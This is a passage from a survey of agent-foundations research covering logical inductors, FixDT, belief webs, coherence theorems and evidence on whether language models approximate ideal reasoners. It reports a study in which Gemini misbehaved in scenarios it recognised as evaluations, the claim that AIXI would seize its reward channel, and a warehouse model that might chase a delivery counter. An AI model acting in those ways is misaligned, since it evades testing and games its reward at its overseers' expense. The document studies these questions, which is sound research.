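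A logical inductor only sets prices, so describing agents with it also requires an account of acting and wanting. These are usually added by definition. Game theory, for example, gives each player a list of moves and a payoff for every outcome, then works out which moves they will make. Vazquez Nuñez wants both to emerge from what the players believe. Inductors are a natural candidate because they can form sensible beliefs about their own beliefs, which agents need to do when they deal with one another. Vazquez Nuñez's *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), which is mainly about large language models, gives a chess example in which choosing well requires a player to model the opponent's model of them. The player leaves a piece undefended, sees the opponent miss it, and makes the next move quickly because a pause would suggest there was something worth looking for.

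### Beliefs that make themselves true

Suppose a predictor is connected to an arm that does whatever the predictor expects it to do. Vazquez Nuñez defines the predictor's *actions* as beliefs that become more likely to be true if the predictor holds them. "I will grab that glass of water" is an action, because expecting to grab the glass is what moves the arm. A *goal* is a belief that is both probable and dependent on the predictor's actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on the predictor's actions, and neither is "I will freeze", because it is improbable.

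This definition of actions is too broad. Believing "I will be hydrated" also tends to make it true, but being hydrated is a result of drinking, not something the arm does. Vazquez Nuñez fixes this by keeping only a smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains everything the predictor has learned about controlling the arm. Once someone knows whether the predictor expects to grab the glass, its belief about hydration adds no information about what the arm will do, so the set excludes that belief.

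The repair works only if someone has already identified the arm. It therefore assumes much of the answer to one of MacDermott's descriptive problems, which was to work out what counts as an action in a system made of atoms. The definition of goals also leaves out wanting. Someone who expects to lie awake all night may lie awake because of that expectation. Their belief is probable and self-fulfilling, but insomnia is hardly their goal. Conversely, a young athlete may badly want an Olympic medal but think winning one is unlikely. Vazquez Nuñez acknowledges the athlete's case and suggests treating long-term goals as biases, meaning beliefs so strongly favoured that other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to fit them.

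*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* also offers some evidence about a real system. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a test scenario as artificial and misbehaved anyway, about a quarter of the time even when it identified the scenario as an evaluation. Vazquez Nuñez thinks the model was continuing the story in whatever way fitted best, as a pure predictor would. That may be right, but an agent with ordinary goals might behave the same way. Gemini avoided the bait when it identified the scenario as a trap and was more willing to misbehave when it identified it as a puzzle or a simulation, where misbehaving would hurt nobody.

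### A robot with two switches

If several beliefs would each make themselves true, evidence can't determine which one to hold. Demski's *FixDT* (2023, short for "fixed-point decision theory") describes a rule for choosing, which he credits mostly to Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. Suppose that if an agent gives an event probability $p$, the event happens with probability $f(p)$. The agent must choose a fixed point, where $f(p)=p$, because any other probability would be wrong if the agent held it. Among the fixed points, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

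For example, suppose a robot's motor has two switches, and each closes independently with probability $p$, the robot's own probability that it will move. If both switches must close, the robot moves with probability $f(p)=p^2$. This equals $p$ only at 0 and 1, so the robot's belief matches its actual chance of moving only if it is sure it will move or sure it will stay still. If moving is better, FixDT recommends being sure of moving. The robot doesn't need a separate list of possible actions, because the motor is just a part of the world that responds to the robot's beliefs.

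Demski doubts that the robot could learn this for itself. He assumes that its beliefs are a weighted mixture of hypotheses, much like traders, and that a hypothesis gains weight by pushing the probability towards what then happens. Say that one hypothesis is the true map, $p^2$, and a false rival holds that the robot moves with only half the probability it expects, $p/2$. If the true map has weight $w$, the robot has to satisfy

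$$w\,p^2+(1-w)\,\frac{p}{2}=p.$$

One solution is $p=0$. The other is $p=(1+w)/2w$, which is greater than 1 unless $w=1$. So if the rival has even 1% of the weight, the robot must expect to stay still. It then stays still, as both hypotheses predicted, so the rival never loses weight for being wrong.

If the motor is wired so that either switch is enough to start it, the robot moves with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. The fixed points are still 0 and 1, but beliefs near them behave very differently.

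| Robot's probability that it will move | Actual probability if both switches must close | Actual probability if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When both switches must close, a robot that is 90% sure of moving moves less often than that, so experience lowers its estimate towards 0. When either switch is enough, experience raises the estimate towards 1. Demski calls a fixed point attractive if nearby beliefs make reality move closer to it, and repulsive if they make reality move away. When either switch is enough, the robot can settle on a probability of about 94% even if the false rival has 10% of the weight. It then moves more than 99% of the time, and the rival, which implied 47%, soon loses its influence.

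Agents can therefore probably learn attractive fixed points, but the best fixed point may be repulsive. A reader commenting on *FixDT* sketched how the learning might work and didn't see why the restriction to attractive fixed points was so bad. In the reader's example, an agent watches two systems, such as lights, and knows that it controls one while the other follows a fair coin. With the attractive response the reader suggests, the agent can begin by expecting each light to be on 68% of the time. The light it controls will be on about 85% of the time and the other about half the time, so the agent can learn which one it controls.

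The restriction matters more for beliefs that affect other people than for a motor, whose wiring an engineer can choose. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. If there are always about 5% more runs than the network forecasts, honest reporters will keep raising the forecast, and the higher forecasts will cause more runs. The network could deliberately forecast too few runs, but viewers might notice and adjust the numbers back up.

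### Training for a race

In June 2026 Ngo proposed *belief webs*, an informal model in which an agent's beliefs mostly agree with closely related beliefs but needn't all agree with one another. He keeps FixDT's idea that actions are self-fulfilling beliefs. But he wants to drop the separate utility function and the search through every fixed point, so he needs the agent's goals to be beliefs too. The idea that goals are beliefs comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory that explains action as the brain making its own optimistic predictions come true.

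Ngo's example is a runner who thinks there is a 25% chance of training this month. The runner has a 36% chance of winning next month's race with training and a 4% chance without it, so the overall chance is

$$0.25\times0.36+0.75\times0.04=0.12.$$

We can represent the goal of winning by raising the runner's probability of winning from 0.12 to 0.28. If the chances of winning with and without training stay at 0.36 and 0.04, the probability $t$ of training has to satisfy $0.36t+0.04(1-t)=0.28$, so $t=0.75$. The runner now expects to train and, because that expectation is self-fulfilling, probably will.

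Ngo sees two problems with this. First, if winning is all that matters, the runner should be certain to train, and the 75% is just a result of the numbers chosen for the example. Second, even if he is certain to train, he has only a 36% chance of winning. If the goal were a 50% chance, no amount of training would be consistent with it, and the runner would have to believe something false, such as that training works better than it does.

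He proposes a repair, which he credits to the researcher davidad, in which a weak force that he calls a *drive* pulls the probability of winning upwards instead of fixing it at a chosen value. Evidence anchors the runner's other beliefs, including the 36% and the 4%. But any probability the runner assigns to training would be self-fulfilling, so the drive can move that one freely.

Ngo doesn't give equations, but a simple model shows why the drive should be small. Let the drive have strength $d$, and let evidence resist changes to the conditional probabilities like a spring of stiffness $k$. The probability of training then rises to 1, and the runner's estimate of the chance of winning after training rises to $0.36+d/k$. If $d/k$ is 0.01, the runner overestimates that chance by one percentage point. As the drive approaches zero, so does the overestimate, but the runner still trains. Ngo suggests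 defining a fully rational agent by this limit.

The definition works only if nothing holds the belief about training in place. But the runner's record of skipping training is also evidence. If that record resists changes to the belief with stiffness $m$, a weak drive $d$ raises the probability of training only to about $0.25+0.32\,d/m$. The probability falls back to 25% as the drive shrinks, so the supposedly rational runner carries on as before. This may describe people well. Ngo mentions habits and says the model helps to explain procrastination, and why a former alcoholic might put so much effort into an identity as a sober person. But if the model is meant as an account of rationality, it has to explain why the runner should disregard past behaviour when deciding what to do.

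Ngo also worries that belief webs can get stuck. For example, the agent with the red and green buttons earns the most by pressing green twice and earns nothing if its two presses differ. If it expects to press red both times, a slightly higher chance of green on either press lowers its expected earnings, so small adjustments to one press at a time never lead it to two greens. FixDT would choose two greens, but only after finding and comparing all the fixed points.

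### Five dollars or ten

With belief webs, Vazquez Nuñez assumes that the agent already has drives, but the other programme is an attempt to find something like drives in the logical induction algorithm. Each trader's stake in the trading firm is half that of the trader before it on the list, so the first trader has about 500,000 times the stake of the twentieth. Inductors that list the traders in different orders therefore start with different opinions. Vazquez Nuñez calls these differences inductive biases and suggests that they could give an agent its character and preferences.

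The main example is a version of the five-and-ten problem that Garrabrant described in 2017. The agent in *Embedded Agency* takes the $5 because it searches for proofs, but an agent that uses a logical inductor can make the same mistake because of a rich trader. Each day, this agent uses the inductor to estimate how much money it will get if it takes the $5 and if it takes the $10, then takes whichever has the higher estimate.

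Suppose a share in "the agent takes the ten" costs 2 cents, and a share in "the agent takes the ten and receives $10" costs 0.1 cents. The inductor's probability of receiving $10, given that the agent takes the ten, is 0.1/2, or 5%. If the agent would otherwise get nothing, the expected value of taking the ten is 50 cents by this estimate, so the agent takes the five.

The rich trader can keep the prices at these levels by selling 100 shares of the longer claim, for 10 cents altogether, and spending the 10 cents on five shares of the shorter one. If the agent took the ten, the trader would have to pay out $100 and receive only $5. But the agent takes the five, so all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. The trader can repeat these bets every day. Traders who bet the other way also break even, so they never become rich enough to correct the price. No trader makes unlimited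 profit, so the inductor satisfies the criterion even though the agent takes $5 for ever.

*FixDT* calls this the "futarchy hack", after a proposed form of government that would use betting markets to predict the effects of policies. Someone with enough money could block a policy by betting that it would be a disaster, and would get the money back when the government didn't adopt it.

Garrabrant thinks the example shows a defect in the decision procedure. One remedy is to make the agent take any action to which the inductor gives a very low probability, say below 1%. The rich trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the ten, and eventually can't afford to control the price. A comment on Garrabrant's 2020 talk *What Would I Do?* points out that this means accepting some real failures to avoid false beliefs about untaken actions. People don't seem to need this remedy, since most of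 them know, without trying it, what would happen if they drove off a cliff.

Experimenting can also lead the agent to a worse choice. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent gets a large bonus for being predicted to take the five. If the bonus is $100 times the inductor's probability that the agent will take the five, an agent that takes it when that probability is 99% gets $104. But when the agent experiments, the prediction stays the same and the ten pays $5 more than the five, so the agent learns to take the ten. As the inductor learns to predict this, the bonus falls to about $1, and the agent ends up with about $11.

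Vazquez Nuñez instead reads the agent in the original example as strongly preferring the five. On this reading, a utility function that ranks ten above five doesn't fit the agent's behaviour, and changing the order of the traders would produce an agent with the opposite preference. In *FixDT*, Demski had similarly wondered whether beliefs might have preferences of their own, so that ruling out an outcome is a kind of vote.

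One can test this reading by changing the payoffs, much as Kenton and colleagues tested their mouse by changing the ice. Suppose the five-dollar bill becomes worth only 20 cents, while the rich trader still makes the ten look as though it is worth 50 cents. The agent switches to the ten and receives $10, and the trader loses money. After enough days like this, the trader can no longer control the price. If the five-dollar bill then regains its value, the agent keeps taking the ten, as one would expect if it wants money and was mistaken about how to get it. An agent that liked the five for its own sake would have gone back to it.

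Vazquez Nuñez defends revealed preferences by arguing that if a preference is just a concept for predicting actions, revealed preferences are the only kind. But by that standard, "it prefers the five" is a worse description than "it wants money and is wrong about the ten", because the first fails to predict what happens after the payoffs change. If we said that the preference changed when the trader went broke, the trader's bets would be the whole explanation, and "preference" would only be another name for the result.

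The idea is more promising where experience can't correct the bias. Someone who has often drunk both tea and coffee may still prefer tea. An untested bet can't explain that, but self-fulfilling beliefs might. If an agent's beliefs control what it drinks, "I will have tea" and "I will have coffee" would each come true if the agent believed it, so no trader has to go broke whichever belief the agent settles on. But the order of the traders may not determine which one that is. When several sets of prices would work, the 2016 algorithm uses the first one its search finds, and the order of that search is chosen separately from the order of the traders. To explain a preference by the order of traders, someone would need to identify a feature of the order from a few of the agent's choices and then use it to predict others. Vazquez Nuñez proposes studying how the order relates to the utility functions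 that fit an inductor's behaviour, but doesn't have a result yet.

### Choices, concepts and computing time

Vazquez Nuñez suggests that a choice may feel open to an agent because it doesn't yet know what it will conclude. An inductor's beliefs settle over time, so on this view the inductor would lose its agency as it became more rational.

This problem is less serious than it looks, because although an inductor's price for any one sentence settles down, each day's decision is a new sentence. In the 2020 talk, Garrabrant considers simple programs that use an inductor's predictions of their own outputs. For example, a program can go left if the inductor's probability that it will do so is below one half, and right otherwise. That probability approaches one half, for the same reason as with liar-like sentences, so the inductor never becomes confident about the next decision. An agent that sensibly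 takes $10 over $5 every day does become predictable, but it isn't obvious that it has stopped choosing, since people are also quite predictable when offered that choice.

Ngo has suggested basing choice on Christiano's earlier probabilistic logic instead. In that logic, a reasoner is never quite certain of its own probabilities, and more than one assignment of probabilities may be consistent. That would leave the reasoner some freedom, but someone would still have to explain why settling on a consistent assignment is like deciding what to do.

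Another obstacle is that inductors have only two levels, sentences and traders. Ngo compares traders to concepts. When the front half of a cat comes round a corner, a "cat" trader could bet on what will appear next. But people build concepts out of other concepts, and traders can't buy shares in other traders. It isn't clear what such a share would pay, since traders are more or less profitable rather than true or false like sentences. One partial workaround is for traders to bet on sentences about what other traders will do. Another, which Garrabrant suggested to Ngo, is to let traders see one another's trades before they happen, though working out the day's trades would then mean finding another fixed point.

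The worst obstacle is probably computing time. Physicists and engineers can often use ideals that no computer can calculate exactly, because they have approximations with known errors. Vazquez Nuñez concedes that logical induction currently has no such approximations. The algorithm tries every trader, and it can't safely leave out the ones far down the list, because a trader with a tiny stake can still make unlimited profits if the reasoner ignores it forever.

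### Only simple traders

Vazquez Nuñez therefore suggests weakening the criterion so that a reasoner only has to avoid exploitation by simple traders. The traders would be listed in order of simplicity, perhaps measured by program length. Ideally, the inductor would still learn that every decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3, but wouldn't have to keep up with the digits of π. Vazquez Nuñez offers this as an example and doesn't find it especially principled.

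The proposal needs a maximum program length. Every trader is a program of some finite length, so without a maximum the criterion would cover the same traders as before, even if they were put in a different order. A maximum of 100 bits would still leave up to $2.5\times10^{30}$ programs, far too many to simulate.

Length is also a poor way to separate 1/3 from π, because the formula for the binary digits of π fits in a short program. A limit on running time would work better, because traders restricted to linear time wouldn't quite be able to use the formula to find the $n$th digit on day $n$.

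A short program can also imitate many longer ones by running through them in turn and giving each a small stake, at least if their possible losses are limited from the start. This could preserve some of the good properties. For example, one fairly short trader could check every sentence for a price that keeps swinging between two levels, so prices would still have to settle. But it also means a limit on length might exclude much less than it seems to.

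An earlier attempt to relax the criterion gained very little. Under that version, a reasoner whose prices never change might succeed if someone had chosen the prices to suit the theorems it would see. Eisenstat did most of the work on a proof that any method that meets the relaxed criterion for *every* deductive process also meets the original one. His collaborator described the result from memory and hadn't written it up, and it may need further assumptions. If it holds, relaxing the criterion this way helps only reasoners fitted to their subject in advance.

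A successful version of the criterion for simple traders would have to drop the demand for arbitrary calculations, keep enough of the theorems to be interesting, and come with an algorithm that someone could approximate. To describe real agents, it would also need a claim about how fast they learn. The original criterion needs such a claim too, but a weaker one would need it more, because more reasoners would satisfy it and an observer could infer less about any of them.

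## Can a theory of ideal reasoners predict real systems?

Relaxing the logical induction criterion would make it easier for a real machine to satisfy, but researchers would still need a reason to think that real machines do satisfy it. The usual argument is that training and competition select against exploitable errors, so more capable systems make fewer of them. On this argument, a system with no exploitable errors satisfies the ideal, so the ideal describes any system that is capable enough, at least approximately.

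Wentworth's selection theorems are attempts to prove versions of this argument. The argument can apply to expected utility, Solomonoff induction or logical induction, and its weakest step differs for each.

### What coherence theorems prove

For expected utility, the step from "unexploitable" to "ideal" relies on *coherence theorems* such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which prove that preferences satisfying certain axioms fit some utility function. These theorems are relevant to exploitation because breaking an axiom can cost money. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a cent for each swap to a preferred fruit, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and three cents less.

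This doesn't show that every unexploitable agent maximises expected utility. The couple who each have a veto over moving house are a counterexample. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory. It suggests that engineers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally consistent but don't form a single utility function.

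The theorems also leave open what counts as an outcome. Any deterministic way of behaving maximises expected utility if every complete history in which the agent behaves that way has utility 1 and every other history has utility 0. Even the fruit swapper maximises expected utility if it values swapping. So calling a system an expected utility maximiser rules out no such behaviour until someone specifies what the utilities are about, such as fruit and money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise consider such analyses only weakly informative about how an AI will behave.

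This step is trivial for logical induction, because a logical inductor is by definition a reasoner that no efficient trader exploits. The problem is in the step before it, because a trader can exploit any reasoner that spends only polynomial time on each day's prices, as the liar-like sentences showed. Training might make a fast system's errors rarer or harder to find, but it can't remove them all.

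Solomonoff induction has a similar problem. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence in which every bit is the one to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. This argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg uses a generalised form of it to show that Solomonoff's approach fails to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor. He also questions whether the approach is a good theoretical ideal for machine learning.

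### Do larger models make fewer exploitable errors?

The most direct evidence about pressure comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. They put each question in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a utility to each event, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that a model picks $x$ over $y$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below

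$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

If a model's preferences make no sense, no set of means and variances will predict its answers well.

Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all triples would form a circle like the apples, bananas and cherries, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

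This is good evidence that larger models give more consistent answers, but consistent answers needn't come from goals. A model trained on text about what people like could rank a pet parrot above a broken leg without having goals about either. Pooling answers across the two orders in which the options are presented also hides some inconsistency, since a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent. In the open-ended questions, the largest models still often failed to name their supposed favourite.

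One finding runs against the pressure argument. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different amount up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a dollar $n$ months away is worth $1/(1+kn)$ now. Across models, this curve fitted better as scale increased, while the *exponential* curve, which reduces value by the same proportion every month, fitted worse. (The researchers set aside models whose answers gave no consistent curve.)

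Hyperbolic discounting is a textbook example of an exploitable pattern. An agent with a discount parameter of $k=0.2$ per month would take $1,000 now over $1,100 in a month, which is worth only $917 to it. But if both payments are a year further off, they are worth $294 and $306, so it prefers the larger one. A trader could charge the agent a dollar to swap the earlier payment for the later one, then another dollar to swap back when the year is up. Exponential discounting doesn't produce such reversals.

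People also tend to discount hyperbolically, which suggests an explanation. Language models first learn to predict human text, and doing that well requires reproducing human mistakes. This training moves a model towards ideal rationality only where people already reason that way. Later training for success at tasks might move it further, but only by correcting errors that lower its performance on those tasks.

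Another approach is to measure how closely a system fits the ideal, without assuming that it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which criticised Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, scores a system by how much better one can predict its choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Suppose the mouse's cheese is on the right, and the mouse goes right nine times out of ten. The best model of a slightly erratic cheese-seeker gives "right" a probability of 0.9, which improves on guessing by

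$$1+0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.53$$

bits per choice. A mouse that always goes right scores 1, and one that goes either way equally often scores 0. The score still depends on which goals the experimenter considers, for the same reason that an unrestricted utility function fits everything. Like *Utility Engineering*, it bears on expected utility and not on logical induction.

### Close to the ideal on average

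The pressure argument supports only the conclusion that capable systems are roughly ideal. That conclusion is useful if roughly ideal systems behave roughly as the theorems say, but Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that such systems can behave very differently.

They consider a predictor trained on many kinds of sequence, which they call environments, where environment $\mu$ has a share $w_\mu$ of the training data. The ideal predictor is a Bayesian mixture that starts with these shares as its probabilities and updates them as it sees each sequence. Suppose a real network falls short of the ideal by at most $\eta$ bits of total prediction loss, averaged over training. Its total squared error in environment $\mu$ is then at most about

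$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The first term is harmless because the ideal predictor has a similar one. The second can be very large for a rare environment. Li and Teng prove that no better bound of this kind is possible.

For example, suppose the ideal predictor gives a certain opening a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The network matches the ideal predictor except that it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the 10,485 bits after this opening. Because the opening is rare, this adds at most 0.01 bits to the network's average loss. But in a deterministic environment that begins with this opening, the network's total squared error is more than 5,200. If that environment's share is also about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total squared error there is at most about 14.

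However, the average loss from the approximation is less than $\eta$ when environments are weighted as they were in training. The loss also stays moderate if no environment becomes much more common than it was in training. Li and Teng think this helps explain how a model can do well on benchmarks but fail in unusual situations.

Prediction errors are a bigger problem for an agent because it chooses which situations to enter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies an agent that plans with a learned predictor and finds that it tends to choose situations where the predictor is too optimistic. If the training data took some branch one time in a hundred and the agent always takes it, the error allowed on that branch grows a hundredfold, and this factor can multiply with the one for rare environments.

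Suwandi also bounds how wrong the agent can be about a plan's value. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the error is at most the chance of entering a branch that the plan makes more than $c$ times as likely as it was in the training data, plus $\sqrt{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta/2}$. With $c=100$ and $\eta=0.001$ bits, the second term is about 0.19, which is enough to reverse a choice between two plans of similar value.

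Both papers are about Bayesian mixtures, including Solomonoff's. The logical induction criterion sets no limit on errors after any particular number of days, so it isn't yet clear what it would mean for a real system to be close to a logical inductor.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what came before, so Solomonoff induction is a natural ideal to compare it with. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim that ordinary training already approximates Solomonoff induction. Researchers have tested the comparison by training networks on the outputs of random programs, and by giving such outputs to models trained on other data.

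Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues took the first approach in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that on the 2024 paper's data, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) did better than every other type, but did worse on sequence lengths they hadn't trained on.

Wyeth (2025), in *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction*, took the second approach in a one-week project. He tested OpenAI's GPT-2 models, trained on web text in 2019, on 10,000 strings of zeros and ones generated by random programs. They easily beat statistical models that look only at the last few bits, even though he had trained those on 10,000 strings of the same kind. A transformer trained specifically for the task did only slightly better than GPT-2. But larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better than smaller ones, and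 Wyeth couldn't tell whether the models were approximating Solomonoff induction or using some other method that works. Almost any method that tries simple patterns in a flexible enough language would do reasonably well on this test.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) fed random characters through randomly initialised neural networks, sometimes repeatedly, and trained transformers on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. Without having seen any real text, the models predicted Wikipedia and computer code better than chance, and better than a Markov model that Bloem fitted to the same passage to predict each character from the previous few. Larger models did better on this real data. When Bloem then trained one of the models on Wikipedia or on code from the Linux operating system, it needed roughly a million fewer examples than a fresh model to reach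 about the same performance, not counting the 20 million artificial ones.

On most of the artificial tests, Bloem's models did no better than the Markov model. They never mastered a source that prints six random bits and then the same six in reverse, although a very short program produces it. Bloem admits that a truly universal predictor would learn this pattern easily.

The main negative result comes from Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Solomonoff's mixture can't be computed, so they built a small version from 177,591 simple programs that print the digits 0, 1 and 2, giving shorter programs more weight. They then measured how much worse language models predict than the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, a standard method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far.

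If a mixture gives a predictor weight $w$, it assigns every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that the predictor does, so its loss is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits greater. If the KT code has a weight of 0.10, the limit is 3.32 bits. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences of 24 digits. The largest excess over the KT code's loss on any one sequence was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median model and 128 for the worst.

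The 3.32-bit threshold is rather arbitrary, because a genuine Solomonoff mixture might give the KT code much less weight than 0.10. The worst model's result is harder to reconcile with such a mixture. Assigning equal probability to the three digits every time loses only $24\log_2 3\approx 38$ bits in total. A mixture that gave this method a weight of even one in a billion could lose at most about 68 bits, but the worst model lost more than 128 because it was very confident in wrong predictions.

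Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit leveled off between 7 and 13 bits behind, as a true mixture could, while three others kept falling further behind. But to get predictions for three digits, Zenil and colleagues had to discard the probability each model put on other text, which was up to 83% for one model. The models that leveled off also put the most probability on other text, so their good results are hard to interpret. Neither size nor later training clearly brought models closer to the program-weighted mixture.

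Zenil and colleagues conclude that learning to predict text doesn't by itself produce a Solomonoff-style predictor, though they accept that networks may learn program-like procedures. They exclude frontier systems such as Fable and Astra, which they say build explicit models as well as predicting text. Their results are compatible with Wyeth's because language models can do well on average over the outputs of random programs and still fail badly on particular sequences, as Li and Teng's theorem allows.

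None of these experiments tests logical induction. A closer test would ask a model for its probabilities on mathematical claims that it has had no time to check. For example, if a program must output 0, 1 or 2, the test could check whether the model's probabilities for the three outputs add up to 1. A good result would be interesting, but it wouldn't show that the model meets the logical induction criterion, because no finite record can show that.

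### Modelling and implementation

The gap between an ideal reasoner and a real machine matters more for some uses of the ideal than for others. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth distinguishes theories that someone could eventually run from theories that only support predictions about very intelligent agents. One such prediction is that AIXI, which plans to maximise its reward, would by default probably seize control of whatever delivers the reward.

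A commenter replied that this is a matter of degree and described four steps.

| How the theory relates to the machine | Example |
|---|---|
| The theorems are about the exact code that runs | Bárász and colleagues' programs, which play the prisoner's dilemma by reading each other's source code |
| The code closely follows an algorithm that the theorems cover, and there are good reasons to think the differences are harmless | A predictor whose proof assumes exact arithmetic, run on a computer that rounds |
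| The theory inspired the code, but heuristics do much of the work | A deep Q-network, which replaces the table of values in an older learning method with a neural network |
| The ideal can't run and bears little resemblance to the machine | AIXI as a model of a future AI that seeks reward |

The last two examples are the commenter's own. Logical induction is on the last step if someone uses it to describe a language model. The experiment Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, with a few very fast traders and gradient descent, would be on the third step.

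The commenter thought that safety requires being as near the top of the table as possible, but models from the bottom can still help show what might go wrong. Wyeth also finds abstract models more useful for predicting that a safety plan will fail than that it will work. If a plan fails for AIXI, its supporters have to explain which difference between AIXI and a real machine will make it work. A plan that succeeds for AIXI may do so only because AIXI has unlimited computing power or stands outside the world. But even predicting failure requires a version of the pressure argument, because a machine that doesn't plan to maximise reward lacks AIXI's reason to seize it.

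### Does the field need experiments?

Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* that it is hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he says, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to know what those laws will produce. Powerful agents don't exist yet, it would be reckless to build one as a test, and existing models don't display what he wants to understand. He compares the field to the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they had computers.

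In a long comment, a critic accused him of giving up the only way to find out that he was wrong. The critic argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may also be unusual among everyday ideas in having such a neat definition. Humans and current models are both somewhat like agents, and models are easy to test. If a theory explains nothing about either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first very powerful machines. Someone else answered that thought experiments and mathematics had given science many of its basic concepts, including relativity and information theory. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded because scientists then checked them against observation.

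Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, saying that string theorists study energies no experiment can reach, agent-foundations researchers study idealised superintelligence, and both use observable phenomena mainly as targets to fit their theories to.

Altair replied that he had not meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, but after a little over three years he had no theory definite enough to test. He also rejected the commenter's description of his subject, saying that he wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter answered that, whatever the field's goal, its method was to study idealised superintelligence.

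Altair is right that nobody can test a theory before it exists, but experiments can also show theorists what needs explaining. One commenter mentioned Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass. Biologists observed this long before Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from how networks such as blood vessels branch. The hyperbolic discounting reported in *Utility Engineering* is a similar clue, since no coherence theorem would have suggested it.

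Altair's position is also hard to keep consistent. If his theory will make predictions about current systems, those systems must have some of the properties it describes, so researchers can already learn something from studying them. Another reply in the thread reported a prediction of this kind, that language models would do reasonably well on the outputs of random programs, and pointed to Wyeth's and Bloem's results. The prediction came from thinking about an ideal, specifically Solomonoff's.

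### Is intelligence like momentum?

These disagreements stem from a deeper one about whether intelligence has a simple theory. In 2018 Richard Ngo criticised what he called "realism about rationality", which expects intelligence to be more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum, he said, has an exact equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but no simple equation gives an animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo doubted that intelligence is more like momentum, and said this was closely connected to his doubts about agent foundations.

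Ngo later wrote, in the discussion of Altair's post, that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised. He would even treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. This change helps explain why he now works on theories such as belief webs.

The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either comparison. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world-models is the kind of exact, general result a realist would hope for. It also avoids much of the pressure argument, since it starts from the agent's performance, which people can measure. But the theorem covers only what the agent knows about its environment. Language models' preferences look messier and more dependent on the models' history.

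A more specific criticism is that early theorists expected an AI to have a decision procedure that was separate from its world-model and simple enough for people to understand. AIXI has this form, since someone could change how it values rewards without changing its sum over programs. In a neural network, training adjusts the same weights for everything, and nobody knows how to remove the part that decides and attach it to a different world-model.

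The criticism is strong against anyone who expects to find AIXI's parts inside a network, but weaker against theories that separate prediction from choice only mathematically. Suwandi's bounds, for example, treat predicting the world and choosing actions as different functions, even when one network does both. Richens and colleagues point out that a competent agent's world-model must be encoded in its network's activations, since its choices depend on them. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's fitted utilities from its activations using a linear formula, and the predictions improved with scale. So the activations contain information about both the world-model and the utilities, but that doesn't mean anyone can change one without affecting the other.

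A logical inductor has no goals, so logical induction doesn't require the assumption of a separate goal system. People make that assumption when they attach a utility function to the inductor, as with the agent that chooses between five and ten dollars. Vazquez Nuñez and Ngo try to avoid it by treating goals as a kind of belief, which is closer to how a network trained only on prediction would have to represent them. But this makes it harder to distinguish what an agent wants from what it expects.

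## What does the choice of reading change about research strategy?

Suppose a company trains a model to run a warehouse and rewards it for each delivery that a counter records. The trained model seems to be pursuing a goal, which might be deliveries or a high number on the counter. In training, the two nearly always coincide. If they differ for one order in 10,000, a model that pursues deliveries earns at most 0.01% less reward than one that pursues a high count, so training barely distinguishes them. A researcher's next step depends on what she thinks agent foundations is for.

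### Three plans for one warehouse

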